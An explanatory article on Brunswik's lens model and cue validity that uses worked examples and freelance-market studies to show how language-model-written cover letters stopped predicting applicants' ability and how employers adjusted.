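# Cue validity and how people relearn whom to trust after a technology shift

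## Cues, validity and the lens model

In the psychology of judgment, a cue is an observable feature from which a person infers something they cannot observe directly. An employer hiring a freelance programmer over the internet, for instance, cannot see whether an applicant is able to do the work, but can see the cover letter. For a long time, a letter tailored to the job was decent evidence of an able applicant, because writing one took time and some grasp of the task. Now anyone can paste a job posting into a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that writes text on request, and get a tailored letter within seconds. The letter looks much the same as before, but it may no longer predict anything about the person who sent it.

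Many of the terms psychologists use for this situation come from Egon Brunswik (1903–1955). The criterion is what the employer wants to judge but can't observe directly, in this case the applicant's ability. Cue validity is how well a cue predicts the criterion in a given environment, such as how well tailoring predicts ability among this employer's applicants. Brunswik called this "ecological validity", a term many psychologists now use for the realism of an experiment. Cue utilization is how strongly the employer's verdicts depend on the cue, whatever its validity. Achievement is the correlation between the verdicts and the criterion over many cases. It is 1 if the verdicts track ability perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated to it, and negative if the employer tends to prefer less able applicants.

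Tailored applications lost validity as a cue to workers' ability on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for one-off digital tasks, after language models arrived. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the site's coding jobs and estimated a correlation of .55 between tailoring and ability before language models. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. Employers' utilization of the cue also fell. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks dropped by 52% after the platform launched its own AI letter-writing tool.

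### The lens model

Brunswik's lens model shows these quantities in one diagram. The cues (tailoring, spelling, asking price and ratings from earlier jobs) form a column in the middle, with the criterion on the left and the employer's judgment on the right. Each line from the criterion to a cue shows that cue's validity, and each line from a cue to the judgment shows that cue's utilization. The lines spread out from the criterion and meet again at the judgment, like light from a lamp passing through a convex lens. An arc over the top connects the criterion directly to the judgment and represents achievement.

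*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) adds that cues usually correlate with one another and that the relationships on both sides of the lens are imperfect. Applicants who tailor their letters may also spell well, in which case an employer who overlooks one of the two cues loses less accuracy than that cue's validity would suggest. An able applicant in a hurry may send a generic letter, and an employer who sees the same application twice may rate it differently the second time.

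Brunswik built the model for vision, where a person has to estimate the size or distance of an object from an image on the retina. The lens analogy came from a colleague, Fritz Heider, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, but the measurement and the experiments were Brunswik's. *Brunswik's original lens model* (Wolf, 2005) collects the passages in which Brunswik explained the idea. He insisted that achievement is a correlation over a whole class of cases, not a single hit or miss. So an employer who makes one excellent hire because of a tailored letter has learned very little about how valid such letters are as a cue. By Brunswik's standard for good judgment, a well-adapted judge uses several cues, because each is fallible, and relies on them in the order of their validity.

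Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik, was the first to apply the lens model outside perception. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes the central study in his 1955 paper. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and the criterion was each patient's score on a standard IQ test. Median achievement was .47. A regression equation that combined the four most valid Rorschach cues reached only .479, so the typical clinician was close to the limit those four cues allowed. When the clinicians could also read records of what the patients had said during the test, the median rose to .64.

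Researchers have since used the model to study weather forecasters, physicians, investors and personnel staff. The lens model equation splits achievement into its components. *Determinants of linear judgment*, by Karelaia and Hogarth, pooled 259 task environments from 78 papers and found fairly high achievement on average, so people can generally use cues with some success.

### What "validity" measures

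Researchers define cue validity in several ways, which can give quite different numbers for the same facts. Suppose half of 100 applicants are able, and 80% of the able applicants send tailored letters, compared with 20% of the rest.

| | Tailored letter | Generic letter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not able | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Research on how people form categories measures a cue's validity as the probability of the category given the cue (Rosch, 1976). Corter and Gluck (1992) illustrate this with wings as a cue for "bird". Here, the validity is the probability that an applicant is able given that the letter is tailored, which is 40 / 50 = .80. Half of all applicants are able, so some researchers subtract this base rate, which leaves .80 − .50 = .30.

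Brunswik measured a cue's validity by its correlation with the criterion. For a two-by-two table, this is the product of the two agreeing cells minus the product of the two disagreeing cells, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals: (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = .60. This happens to be close to the .55 that Galdin and Silbert estimated for the real market.

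The remaining definition of validity comes from work on simple decision rules. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed that people choosing between two options use a rule they called "take the best": go through the cues in order of validity, stop at the first one on which the options differ, and ignore the rest. A cue's validity here is how often the option with a feature scores higher on the criterion than the option without it. Among the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, when only one city in a pair had a major-league soccer team, that city was the larger one 87% of the time.

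The cover-letter table yields 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of one tailored and one generic letter. The tailored letter comes from the abler applicant in 1,600 pairs and from the less able one in 100. In the other 800, both applicants are able or neither is. Such ties are rare with city populations but common when the criterion has only two values, and the cue's validity depends on how they are counted. *R/cue_validity.R*, a file in the heuristica package for the statistics language R, divides correct inferences by correct plus incorrect ones, which drops the ties and gives 1,600 / 1,700 = .94. Counting every tie as a failure would give 1,600 / 2,500 = .64.

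The table below shows how the measures change when the environment changes. In the "Everyone tailors" column, 80% of the less able applicants also send tailored letters, as they might if they had a language model. In the "Ability is rare" column, able and less able applicants tailor their letters at their original rates, but only 10 applicants in 100 are able.

| Measure of validity | Original table | Everyone tailors | Ability is rare |
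|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | .80 | .50 | .31 |
| Excess over the base rate | .30 | 0 | .21 |
| Correlation | .60 | 0 | .41 |
| Take-the-best validity | .94 | .50 | .94 |

The conditional probability is the easiest measure to misread, because its meaning depends on how common ability is. A value of .50 means that tailoring is useless if half the applicants are able, but even .31 is quite informative if only a tenth are, because it triples the employer's chances of picking an able applicant. Take-the-best validity does not change when ability becomes rare, but it leaves out how often the cue separates the options. Lee and Zhang (2012), in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*, illustrate this with the German capital. Being the national capital is a perfectly valid cue to which of two cities is larger, since Berlin is the largest city, but it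 can only decide pairs that include Berlin, about 2% of the total.

A labour market where language models are widespread could become like that. Suppose that 99 of the 100 applicants tailor their letters and the one who does not is unable to do the job. Take-the-best validity is then 1.00, although the cue again separates only 2% of pairs. The correlation is .10, which is closer to how useful an employer would find the cue.

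A cue's validity depends on the environment, whichever measure is used. Lee and Zhang computed validities for cities in four countries. Having a team in the top soccer league has a take-the-best validity of about .88 in both Germany and Italy but .66 in the United Kingdom. Being a state capital has a validity of .77 in Germany and .59 in the United States. Someone who learned these cues in Germany and moved to a country where they are less valid would keep trusting them too much, because the cues themselves would look the same.

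Lens-model research mostly reports correlations, which also make a reversal easy to see. If able people sent generic letters and the others sent tailored ones, in the same proportions as before, the correlation would be −.60.

### Validity and utilization

Validity depends on the applicants, whereas utilization describes how the employer uses the cues. A researcher can measure utilization without questioning the employer, by relating a long series of verdicts to the cues present each time. Hammond fitted a regression model to each of the ten clinicians' judgments of 39 patients. The models predicted the same clinicians' judgments of another 39 patients with a median correlation of .85. They also showed that the clinicians differed widely. Dhami and Mumpower quote Hammond as saying that some were "using invalid cues, others neglected the valid ones".

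When the environment is stable and people learn the right answer after each judgment, their utilization of cues can come to match the cues' validity. In a 1962 experiment by Summers, summarized in Holzworth's (1999) *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies*, ninth-grade pupils used three visual cues to predict a criterion, and their utilization of each cue was proportional to its validity throughout. The lens model does not guarantee this match. An employer who called back exactly those applicants with tailored letters would have an achievement of .60 in the original table and zero once everyone tailors their letters, even though the employer's utilization of the cue would be the same in both cases.

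A correlation can be a misleading measure of utilization because it shrinks when the cue varies less. Suppose an employer calls back 60% of applicants who send tailored letters and 20% of those who send generic ones. With 50 letters of each kind, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks is .41. With 80 tailored letters and 20 generic ones, it is .32, though the employer's callback rates are the same. So a fall in such a correlation, like the one Cui and colleagues report, need not come entirely from employers changing how they respond to tailoring.

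### Cues and signals

A cover letter is a signal as well as a cue, because the applicant writes it in order to be judged by it. A soccer team is a cue to a city's size but not a signal of it, since cities don't found teams to seem large. Animals use signals too. Gigerenzer and Goldstein mention male toads, which infer a rival's size from the pitch of its croak before deciding whether to fight, so a small toad with a deep croak can fool them.

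In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 account, which Galdin and Silbert build on, a signal stays informative because it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality it signals. If a better chance of being hired is worth half an hour's work to any applicant, an able programmer who sees at once what the job involves and can tailor a letter in fifteen minutes will write one, while a weaker programmer who would need an hour won't bother. If a language model cuts the time to one minute for both, that difference disappears and both send the letter, so the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart. Charging everyone the same fee per letter would make letters expensive without making them informative again, unless able applicants also had more to gain from the job.

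When a cue is a signal, its utilization can affect its validity. The more weight employers give to tailoring, the more reason applicants have to produce it, and an easy way of producing it will spread fastest where employers rely on it most. This feedback is mostly absent in vision, Brunswik's original case, because distant objects do not change their appearance in response to the observer's judgments. Cues that were not produced for the occasion, or that take years to build up, are also less susceptible to it.

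### Three judgments that "trust" runs together

When people talk about trusting a text, or trusting AI, they may be judging whether a human or an AI wrote the text, whether a given answer in it is correct, or whether its source is generally reliable.

The employer faces all of these questions with a single letter. On Freelancer.com, employers could not see which letters came from the AI tool. Knowing would not have settled much, because an excellent programmer may let an AI draft an accurate letter, and people wrote false ones by hand long before. The employer also has to judge whether a particular statement is correct, such as the applicant's claim to have built ten online shops, and whether the source is reliable, meaning that this freelancer usually delivers. The platform's reputation score, which summarizes past work, is a cue to the freelancer's reliability, and Cui and colleagues found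 that its correlation with callbacks rose by 22% after the tool arrived.

A feature can be valid for one of these criteria and useless for another. Cui and colleagues estimate that using the AI tool raised the tailoring of a letter by 1.31 standard deviations. Close tailoring could therefore become evidence of AI authorship in the same period that it stopped predicting whether a hired worker would finish the job. An employer who rejected tailored letters on that ground would be treating a cue to authorship as a cue to incompetence, and would need separate evidence that AI authorship predicts incompetence.

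A system's general reliability serves as the base rate for judging a single answer. If an AI system answers 90% of some class of questions correctly, a user with no other cue should be 90% confident in each answer. Suppose the system hedges in half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. A hedged answer then has a 64% chance of being correct, and an unhedged one has a 94% chance. If wrong answers are just as fluent as right ones, fluency should not change the user's confidence. Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with the actual reliability of what is trusted. A user's trust can be calibrated to the system without being calibrated to each answer, because the user may know the 90% figure exactly and still not know which answers to check.

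## What happens to accuracy when a cue loses its validity

Most judges use several cues, so they usually keep some accuracy when one cue loses its validity. How much they keep depends on how well the other cues predict the criterion and how much weight the judges still give the invalid cue. The lens model equation separates these two influences.

### The lens model equation

Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published a first version of the equation in 1964, and the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker simplified it later that year. According to Holzworth, Hursch and colleagues wanted to show that the statistical properties of an environment limit how accurate anyone can be in it. Without measuring those limits, a researcher can't tell whether someone's judgments are inaccurate because the person judges poorly or because the task is hard.

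The researcher takes a set of cases, such as 100 applicants, and fits two regression equations to the same cues. One predicts the applicants' ability and the other predicts the employer's verdicts. Each equation gives every cue a weight, and each leaves an error for every applicant, which is the part that the weighted cues miss. Achievement is then:

Achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

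Re is task predictability, the correlation between the applicants' actual ability and the ability that the first equation predicts. No other fixed weighting of these cues gives a higher correlation. Rs is consistency, the correlation between the employer's actual verdicts and the verdicts that the second equation predicts. It falls if the employer weights the cues differently from day to day. G is matching, the correlation between the two equations' predictions. It is 1 if the employer's weights are proportional to the best ones.

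C is the correlation between the two equations' errors, and reflects whatever the linear models miss. Suppose able applicants tend to ask a shrewd question in their letters, which the employer notices but the researcher has not recorded. The employer will then rate some applicants higher than the recorded cues predict, and those applicants will also tend to be abler than the cues predict, so C will be positive. C can also be positive if a cue matters only in combination with another and the employer knows this. If C is 0, achievement is G × Re × Rs.

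### An example with three cues

Suppose an employer judges programmers by three uncorrelated cues: the polish of their letters (validity .6), their ratings from earlier jobs (.3) and their years of experience (.2). Because the cues are uncorrelated, Re is the square root of the sum of their squared validities, √(.36 + .09 + .04) = .70. The employer weights the cues in proportion to their validities (G = 1), with a consistency of .9 and C = 0. Achievement is therefore 1 × .70 × .90 = .63.

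If language models make everyone's letters equally polished on average, whatever the applicant's ability, the validity of polish drops to 0 and Re falls to √(.09 + .04) = .36. If the employer keeps the old weights, G falls too. It equals the sum of the old weights, each multiplied by its cue's new validity, divided by the product of the old and new Re: (.6 × 0 + .3 × .3 + .2 × .2) / (.70 × .36) = .52. Achievement is then .52 × .36 × .90 = .17. An employer who relearns fully, and so gives polish no weight, has a G of 1 again and an achievement of .32.

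The table gives the results for other validities of polish, with everything else unchanged.

| Validity of polish | Re | G with old weights | Achievement with old weights | Achievement if the employer ignores polish | Achievement after full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .6 | .70 | 1.00 | .63 | .32 | .63 |
| .3 | .47 | .94 | .40 | .32 | .42 |
| 0 | .36 | .52 | .17 | .32 | .32 |
| −.3 | .47 | −.15 | −.06 | .32 | .42 |
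| −.6 | .70 | −.47 | −.30 | .32 | .63 |

When polish becomes worthless, an employer who keeps the old weights loses .46 in achievement, and relearning can recover only about a third of that. Recovering the rest would require a new cue, because the three existing cues now contain less information about ability. For example, adding a work sample with a validity of .5, uncorrelated with the other cues, would raise the relearner's achievement from .32 to .55.

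An employer who keeps the old weights does worse with a reversed cue than with one that has no validity, because they now favour polished applicants, who are less likely to be able. An employer who relearns the weights does better with the reversed cue, because a validity of −.3 is as informative as one of +.3 if the employer counts polish against an applicant. Ignoring polish altogether loses that gain, though it may feel prudent.

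When polish still has half its original validity, the old weights are nearly as accurate as the best ones (.40 against .42). The employer's hires are noticeably worse by then, but relearning the weights would hardly help. Relearning starts to help as the validity approaches zero. Once polish is worthless, an employer who is halfway through relearning, and still gives it half its former weight, reaches an accuracy of .25.

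An employer who had weighted all three cues equally from the start would have had an achievement of .57 instead of .63, but it would have dropped to .26 instead of .17 when polish became worthless. Weights adapted closely to one environment can therefore do worse than equal weights when the environment changes. Equal weights can also do well without any change. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) predicted how professors at the University of Oregon would rate their graduate students from test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's college. Weights estimated from the data gave a correlation of .38 on new cases, and equal weights gave .48. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of .19.

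The example is simpler than most real tasks because its cues are uncorrelated. When cues correlate, one with no validity of its own can still be worth using. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, describes a textbook case in which one cue has a validity of .40, another has a validity of 0, and the two correlate at .707. The best equation gives the second cue a negative weight, which raises the multiple correlation from .40 to .57. In hiring, the invalid cue might be signs of AI use in the letter. Even if these signs reveal nothing about ability by themselves, they may let an employer discount the tailoring that came from the AI.

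An employer cannot tell from achievement alone how much of a loss is recoverable. Dawes describes a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival, so the doctors had useful information but failed to combine it. Researchers can also use the equation to find the source of a loss. In *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, nurses assessed simulated patients less accurately than patients described on paper. Their consistency was the same in both settings, but G was lower for the simulated patients, so the loss came from how the nurses weighted the vital signs.

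### Typical values

The table below uses averages from the 2007 working paper of Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, which covers 259 task environments. The version published in 2008 covers 249. Many of the environments come from experiments in which people practised the task over several blocks of trials, so the table also shows the environments without such practice. The last column comes from Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013). *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* excludes every study with feedback or a chance to learn, on the grounds that managers and physicians often never find out whether they were right.

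| | Karelaia and Hogarth, all environments | Karelaia and Hogarth, no practice | Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | .55 | .44 | .39 |
| Matching (G) | .81 | .70 | .63 |
| Task predictability (Re) | .79 | .72 | .73 |
| Consistency (Rs) | .80 | .77 | .77 |
| C | .05 | .09 | left out |

Some of the shortfall comes from imperfect measurement. When Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann corrected for it, achievement rose to .45 and G to .77. Even so, the employer in the example, with a G of 1 and an Rs of .9, is better than most real judges. Someone with the average G and Rs from the first column would start with an achievement of .45 in that environment, instead of the employer's .63.

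This kind of example is also hard for people. Polish has a weight of .6, more than ratings (.3) and experience (.2) combined, and ratings have more weight than experience. In environments with this pattern, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average achievement of .51, compared with .66 where all cues deserved equal weight. Matching and consistency were both lower too. Matching (G) also varied with the number of cues, averaging .88 with two or three cues and .71 with more.

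Across all the environments, G had practically no correlation with Re (−.01), which means that people matched their weights to noisy environments about as well as to predictable ones. That is mildly encouraging for someone whose best cue has just failed, since the right weights may be no harder to find in a less predictable task. In the 45 field studies with the relevant data, however, Re and Rs correlated at .52, so judges were less consistent where the cues predicted less. If consistency also falls within one environment as its cues deteriorate, the example's constant consistency of .9 is too optimistic. At .7, the relearner's accuracy would be .25 instead of .32 after polish became worthless. But the correlation comes from comparing different tasks and judges, not from following the same people through a change.

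The average C is small, partly because many experimenters generated the criterion from the cues themselves, which left judges no other valid information to find. It was .17 in studies of experts and .13 in studies where people had to identify the cues themselves. The C term matters more when the measured cues become less valid, because its multiplier √(1 − Re²) grows. If the unrecorded information stayed valid, a C of .17 would add .05 to the accuracy of the employer in the example in the original environment and .07 once polish was worthless.

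### Do people think in weighted sums?

Hoffman called regression models of judgment "paramorphic". As Dawes explains the term, a weighted average can simulate what judges, such as employers, do even though they do not compute one. According to *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026), Gigerenzer and Elke Kurz doubted that people carefully weigh every cue when simpler strategies are about as accurate. They also objected that regression leaves out the order in which people look at cues and the point at which they stop.

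Suppose that in the three-cue example each cue is either present or absent, and the employer chooses between two applicants. An employer who adds up weights of .6, .3 and .2 will make the same choices as one who uses take-the-best, because the two lesser cues together weigh less than polish. Someone who saw only the choices could not tell which method an employer used.

Studies differ on whether people weight and sum cues. In experiments by Arndt Bröder, cited by Scholten and colleagues, participants who used take-the-best were a majority only under tight constraints, such as having to pay to see each cue. In the other environments he tested, most participants weighted and summed. But Azuma and Cronbach (1966), as summarized by Holzworth, found that people learning a task with several cues divided the cases into groups and worked out a separate rule for each. They concluded that a correlation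 between cue and response over all cases is at best a first approximation to how people learn such a task.

Hoffman replied with a narrower claim. He used "mental process" to mean only a functional relationship between the information a judge receives and the resulting judgment, and he thought a model adequate if it predicted the judgments well. That is enough for studying accuracy, since the two employers who make the same choices also make the same mistakes when polish loses its validity. The lens model equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the judge reached the judgments, and anything the linear models miss shows up in Rs and C.

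Linear models of judges also predict well, often better than the judges themselves. Such a model applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency, so its expected accuracy is G × Re. This averaged .64 in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, compared with .55 for the judges. Kaufmann and Wittmann reached the same conclusion in a later meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016). These results are good evidence that inconsistency makes people less accurate, but weak evidence that people think in weighted sums. As Dawes points out, linear models predict well whenever more of each cue goes with more of the criterion, whatever the values of the other cues. A model of a judge also keeps its original weights when a cue's validity changes. In the example, a model of the original employer would have an accuracy of .70 while polish was valid, compared with .63 for the employer. After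 the validity of polish reversed to −.3, the model's accuracy would be −.07 and the employer's −.06.

Researchers can also apply the method to machines, because it requires no assumptions about thought. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, compared the cue weights of ten language models with those implicit in 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Their measure of the match, which corresponds to G when the cues are uncorrelated, ranged from −.21 to .84, and the models with better-matched weights were more accurate. In a second test, on consumer credit, models with similar accuracy rated applicants very differently. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of the applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% of the same applicants as good risks, but their overall accuracy was 52.5% and 48.3%, respectively.

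The objection is stronger when weights are changing. Scholten and colleagues argue that the equation cannot show when a judge alters the use of a cue, and Karelaia and Hogarth regret that the method estimates a single set of weights for all of a person's judgments. Suppose the employer in the example judges 100 applicants with the old weights, relearns overnight, and judges another 100 with the new ones, at a consistency of .9 on both days. A single regression over all 200 judgments would estimate consistency at about .78, which would make the relearning look like carelessness, and would give polish a moderate weight that the employer never used. To detect relearning, a researcher has to estimate the weights separately for successive runs of judgments, each with enough cases to give stable estimates.

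## How generative AI weakened or reversed familiar cues, and how employers responded

According to Spence, a signal is informative when it is harder to send for people who lack the quality than for people who have it. In a podcast episode with the economist Bo Cowgill, named after his paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Benzell and Fradkin give the example of a tribe that admits only people who have killed a lion. Once the tribe gets guns, anyone can pass the test, so it no longer identifies the strong.

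The ratio between the times two applicants need matters more than how long either takes. In the earlier example, a tailored letter took an able programmer 15 minutes and a weaker one an hour, and a better chance of getting the job was worth 30 minutes to either. Suppose they can also tailor more or less thoroughly, with the time rising in proportion. The weaker programmer will do at most half a letter's worth of tailoring, which takes 30 minutes, and the able one can do slightly more than that in about 7.5 minutes. Now suppose a language model cuts the time for a full letter to 5 minutes for the able programmer and 10 for the weaker one. The weaker programmer will now do up to three letters' worth, and the able one needs just over 15 minutes to exceed that. Each letter takes both of them less time than before, but the able programmer has to spend twice as long to show the same ability, because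 the ratio of their times has fallen from 4 to 2.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, derives this effect in a fuller model, in which the extra work can outweigh the time AI saves. If standing out takes too much effort, both kinds of applicant may send the same letter and get the same assessment, which economists call pooling. Cover letters are prone to this because they can only be tailored so far to one job description. Cowgill told Benzell and Fradkin that a test with more room to excel might instead let talented people pull further ahead when they use AI.

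### Who uses the tool

Employers usually can't see who used AI, so they have to judge a mix of assisted and unassisted letters. How strong a tailored letter is as evidence of ability therefore depends on which applicants use AI. In the original cover-letter table, 40 of the 50 able applicants sent tailored letters, compared with 10 of the other 50.

Suppose 60% of the able applicants and 60% of the others start using a tool that tailors every letter, while everyone else writes as before. Of the 50 able applicants, 30 use the tool and 16 of the remaining 20 tailor by hand, for a total of 46 tailored letters. Of the 50 others, 30 use the tool and 4 of the remaining 20 tailor by hand, for a total of 34. The chance that a tailored letter comes from an able applicant falls from .80 to 46 / 80 = .575. Suppose instead that only 30% of the able applicants use the tool but 90% of the others do, perhaps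 because good writers see less need for it.

| | Nobody uses the tool | 60% of everyone uses it | 30% of the able and 90% of the rest use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letters (able / not able) | 40 / 10 | 46 / 34 | 43 / 46 |
| Generic letters (able / not able) | 10 / 40 | 4 / 16 | 7 / 4 |
| Chance of ability, given a tailored letter | .80 | .575 | .48 |
| Chance of ability, given a generic letter | .20 | .20 | .64 |
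| Correlation between tailoring and ability | .60 | .30 | −.10 |

When able and less able applicants adopt the tool at the same rate, an employer who rejects generic letters is right as often as before, because only people without the tool send them. But only 20 of the 100 letters are now generic, down from 50, and the employer's mistakes now come from trusting the other 80 too much.

When less able applicants adopt the tool far more often than able ones, the probability that the sender of a tailored letter is able falls to .48, slightly below the base rate of .50. Generic letters become fairly good evidence of ability, though only 11 applicants send them. Such a reversal requires very uneven adoption. If no able applicants used the tool, more than 75% of less able applicants would have to use it before the correlation between tailoring and ability turned negative. If 30% of able applicants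 used it, the threshold would be 82.5%. Any widespread use of such a tool weakens the cue, so employers should expect weakened cues more often than reversed ones.

### Copying known cues

People can also copy a cue once they learn that others judge them by it. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, give an example from online shopping. Researchers had compiled guidelines for consumers on the linguistic features that distinguish real product reviews from fake ones. Anyone who wants to write fake reviews can give a language model the same guidelines as a list of patterns to avoid.

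Meng and colleagues found that people told real reviews from AI-written ones with 50.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that readers either had no valid cues or didn't use them, but it doesn't show that copying was the reason. They also point out that there is little direct evidence that anyone deliberately exploits consumers' rules of thumb.

Employers publish much of what they look for in applicants. Freelancer.com's AI writing tool uses the job description and the worker's profile to write letters, so a letter can reflect what the employer asked for in the description even if the applicant hasn't read it. Applicants can copy only the features they know about and can change at will. If an employer checks whether applicants ask a sensible question, that cue would stay valid for longer if the employer kept the check private than if the job advertisement mentioned it.

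### Complex prose in scientific papers

Scientific writing provides evidence of a reversal. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and used a statistical detector to identify abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. They then checked which preprints posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

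More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers without detectable AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The pattern held in three archives covering different fields, and also when Kusumegi and colleagues used reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, ICLR 2024. Promotional language showed the same reversal.

For a reader who can't tell which papers are AI-assisted, complex prose could be a weak positive cue, a useless one or a negative one, depending on how common AI assistance is and how good the assisted papers are on average. To use the reversal, the reader would need a second cue that indicates whether a paper was AI-assisted.

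The detector misses authors who heavily edit what the model wrote, so the AI-assisted group probably overrepresents those who changed little. Within that group, complex prose may partly reflect careless editing.

A more serious problem is that the criterion is a human judgment. If reviewers recognized the style of language models and marked papers down for it, complex AI-assisted papers would do worse even if the research was just as good. The negative relationship would then partly reflect reviewers' use of the cue rather than its validity. The conference data don't settle this, because reviewers produced those scores too. A measure that doesn't depend on reactions to the prose, such as whether the results replicate, would be better evidence.

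Meanwhile, reviewers have more to read. Researchers who adopted language models then posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive, than similar researchers who did not. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing will pay more attention to authors' reputations and institutions.

### How tailoring lost its validity on Freelancer.com

For hiring, Galdin and Silbert have a criterion closer to actual performance. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs that employers posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored applicants' letters from 0 to 18 on nine questions, with double weight on the five about tailoring, such as whether the applicant understood the goal of the task. Letters that were nearly identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. Galdin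 and Silbert also used click data to measure effort as the time between a worker opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, this time averaged a minute and a half.

In that period, workers who took longer wrote more tailored letters. Among those who got the job, each additional point on the 18-point tailoring scale was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing it with a five-star rating. In the sample from after March 2024, the tailoring score no longer predicted a five-star finish, but effort still did, almost as well as before. Among letters from the platform's AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time to produce. Tailoring had been a cue to effort, and therefore to ability, until language models broke its connection to effort. Effort still indicated ability, but employers couldn't see it.

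Galdin and Silbert also simulated what would happen if letters carried no information at all. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth for ability get hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers are about as well off as before, because wages fall by 5%. The model was fitted to data from before ChatGPT, so these figures estimate the effect of losing the signal by itself and do not measure who got hired after ChatGPT's release. The correlation of .55 between tailoring and ability comes from the same model, which estimates each worker's ability from their effort and asking price.

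### Did employers relearn?

Galdin and Silbert measured utilization by calculating how much less an applicant would have to bid to be as attractive as one whose letter was one standard deviation more tailored. The difference was $25.67 before language models and $14.85 after March 2024. Since tailoring no longer predicted how the job would turn out, employers seem to have made less than half the adjustment they needed to make.

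The change looks smaller than it was because the standard deviation of scores rose from 2.96 points to 4.63, so the $14.85 figure covers a much larger difference between letters. Dividing the estimated effect of one point by the effect of one dollar gives about $9.20 per point before language models and $3.30 afterwards. Employers' response to the same difference between two letters therefore fell by 64%, compared with 42% when measured per standard deviation.

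The validity estimate is also imprecise, because it rests on 1,659 hires after March 2024. With controls for reputation, price and country, each point of tailoring raised the chance of a five-star finish by 1.6 percentage points before language models and by 0.25 points afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the later figure extends to about 0.76 points, nearly half the original effect. If the true effect were near that upper limit, employers who had cut their response by 64% would have relearned fully, or even overcorrected.

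Selection into hiring adds to the uncertainty, because Galdin and Silbert could observe performance only for workers who got the job. An employer who hires someone with a generic letter usually has another reason, such as an impressive portfolio. Hired workers with generic letters are therefore better than most people who send them, which makes tailoring look less valid than it is. This bias should be larger when employers rely heavily on tailoring, as they did before language models, so it would not produce the drop in validity by itself. But the average job received 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, compared with 29 before, and choosing from a larger pool could have made the bias worse.

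Galdin and Silbert also tracked employers' responses in two-month windows. They compared letters three points apart in every window, so the wider spread of scores doesn't distort the results. Before ChatGPT, the higher-scoring letter had a 30% to 40% better chance of winning the job. This advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and fell to about 10% after the platform introduced its own tool in April 2023. The estimates for spring and summer 2024 imply roughly the same figure. Employers thus seem to have made most of the adjustment within months and then kept giving tailoring a little weight for another year.

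This curve describes the market as a whole, and individual employers may have behaved differently. An average response of 10% could come from everyone giving tailoring a little weight, or from a minority who trusted it as much as ever. Few employers could have discovered the change from their own hires, since the average employer in the sample posted fewer than two jobs in each period. The average letter became much more tailored only when the platform's tool arrived, so the first employers to adjust may have been reacting more to news about ChatGPT than to anything they noticed in the letters.

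### Callbacks, offers and review scores

Cui and colleagues studied the arrival of the platform's AI tool more closely, using 5.5 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post, and counted a callback when the employer started a private chat with the applicant. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so the researchers could compare changes in these workers' letters and callbacks with changes among other workers.

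Weaker writers benefited most. The gain in tailoring was 27% smaller for the best writers than for the worst. Workers sent over three quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button, so most barely edited them.

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and the link with job offers fell by 79%. Cui and colleagues call these links correlations, but they calculated them from regression slopes, which show how much the chance of a callback or offer rises with each unit of tailoring. A slope doesn't shrink just because letters vary less, so the earlier warning about correlations doesn't apply in the same way. But a slope can still fall when employers read letters exactly as before. Before the tool, a letter that shared many words with the job post probably also contained a sensible plan for the work. If employers had always looked for the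 plan, and the tool repeated the words without it, shared words would become more weakly linked to callbacks.

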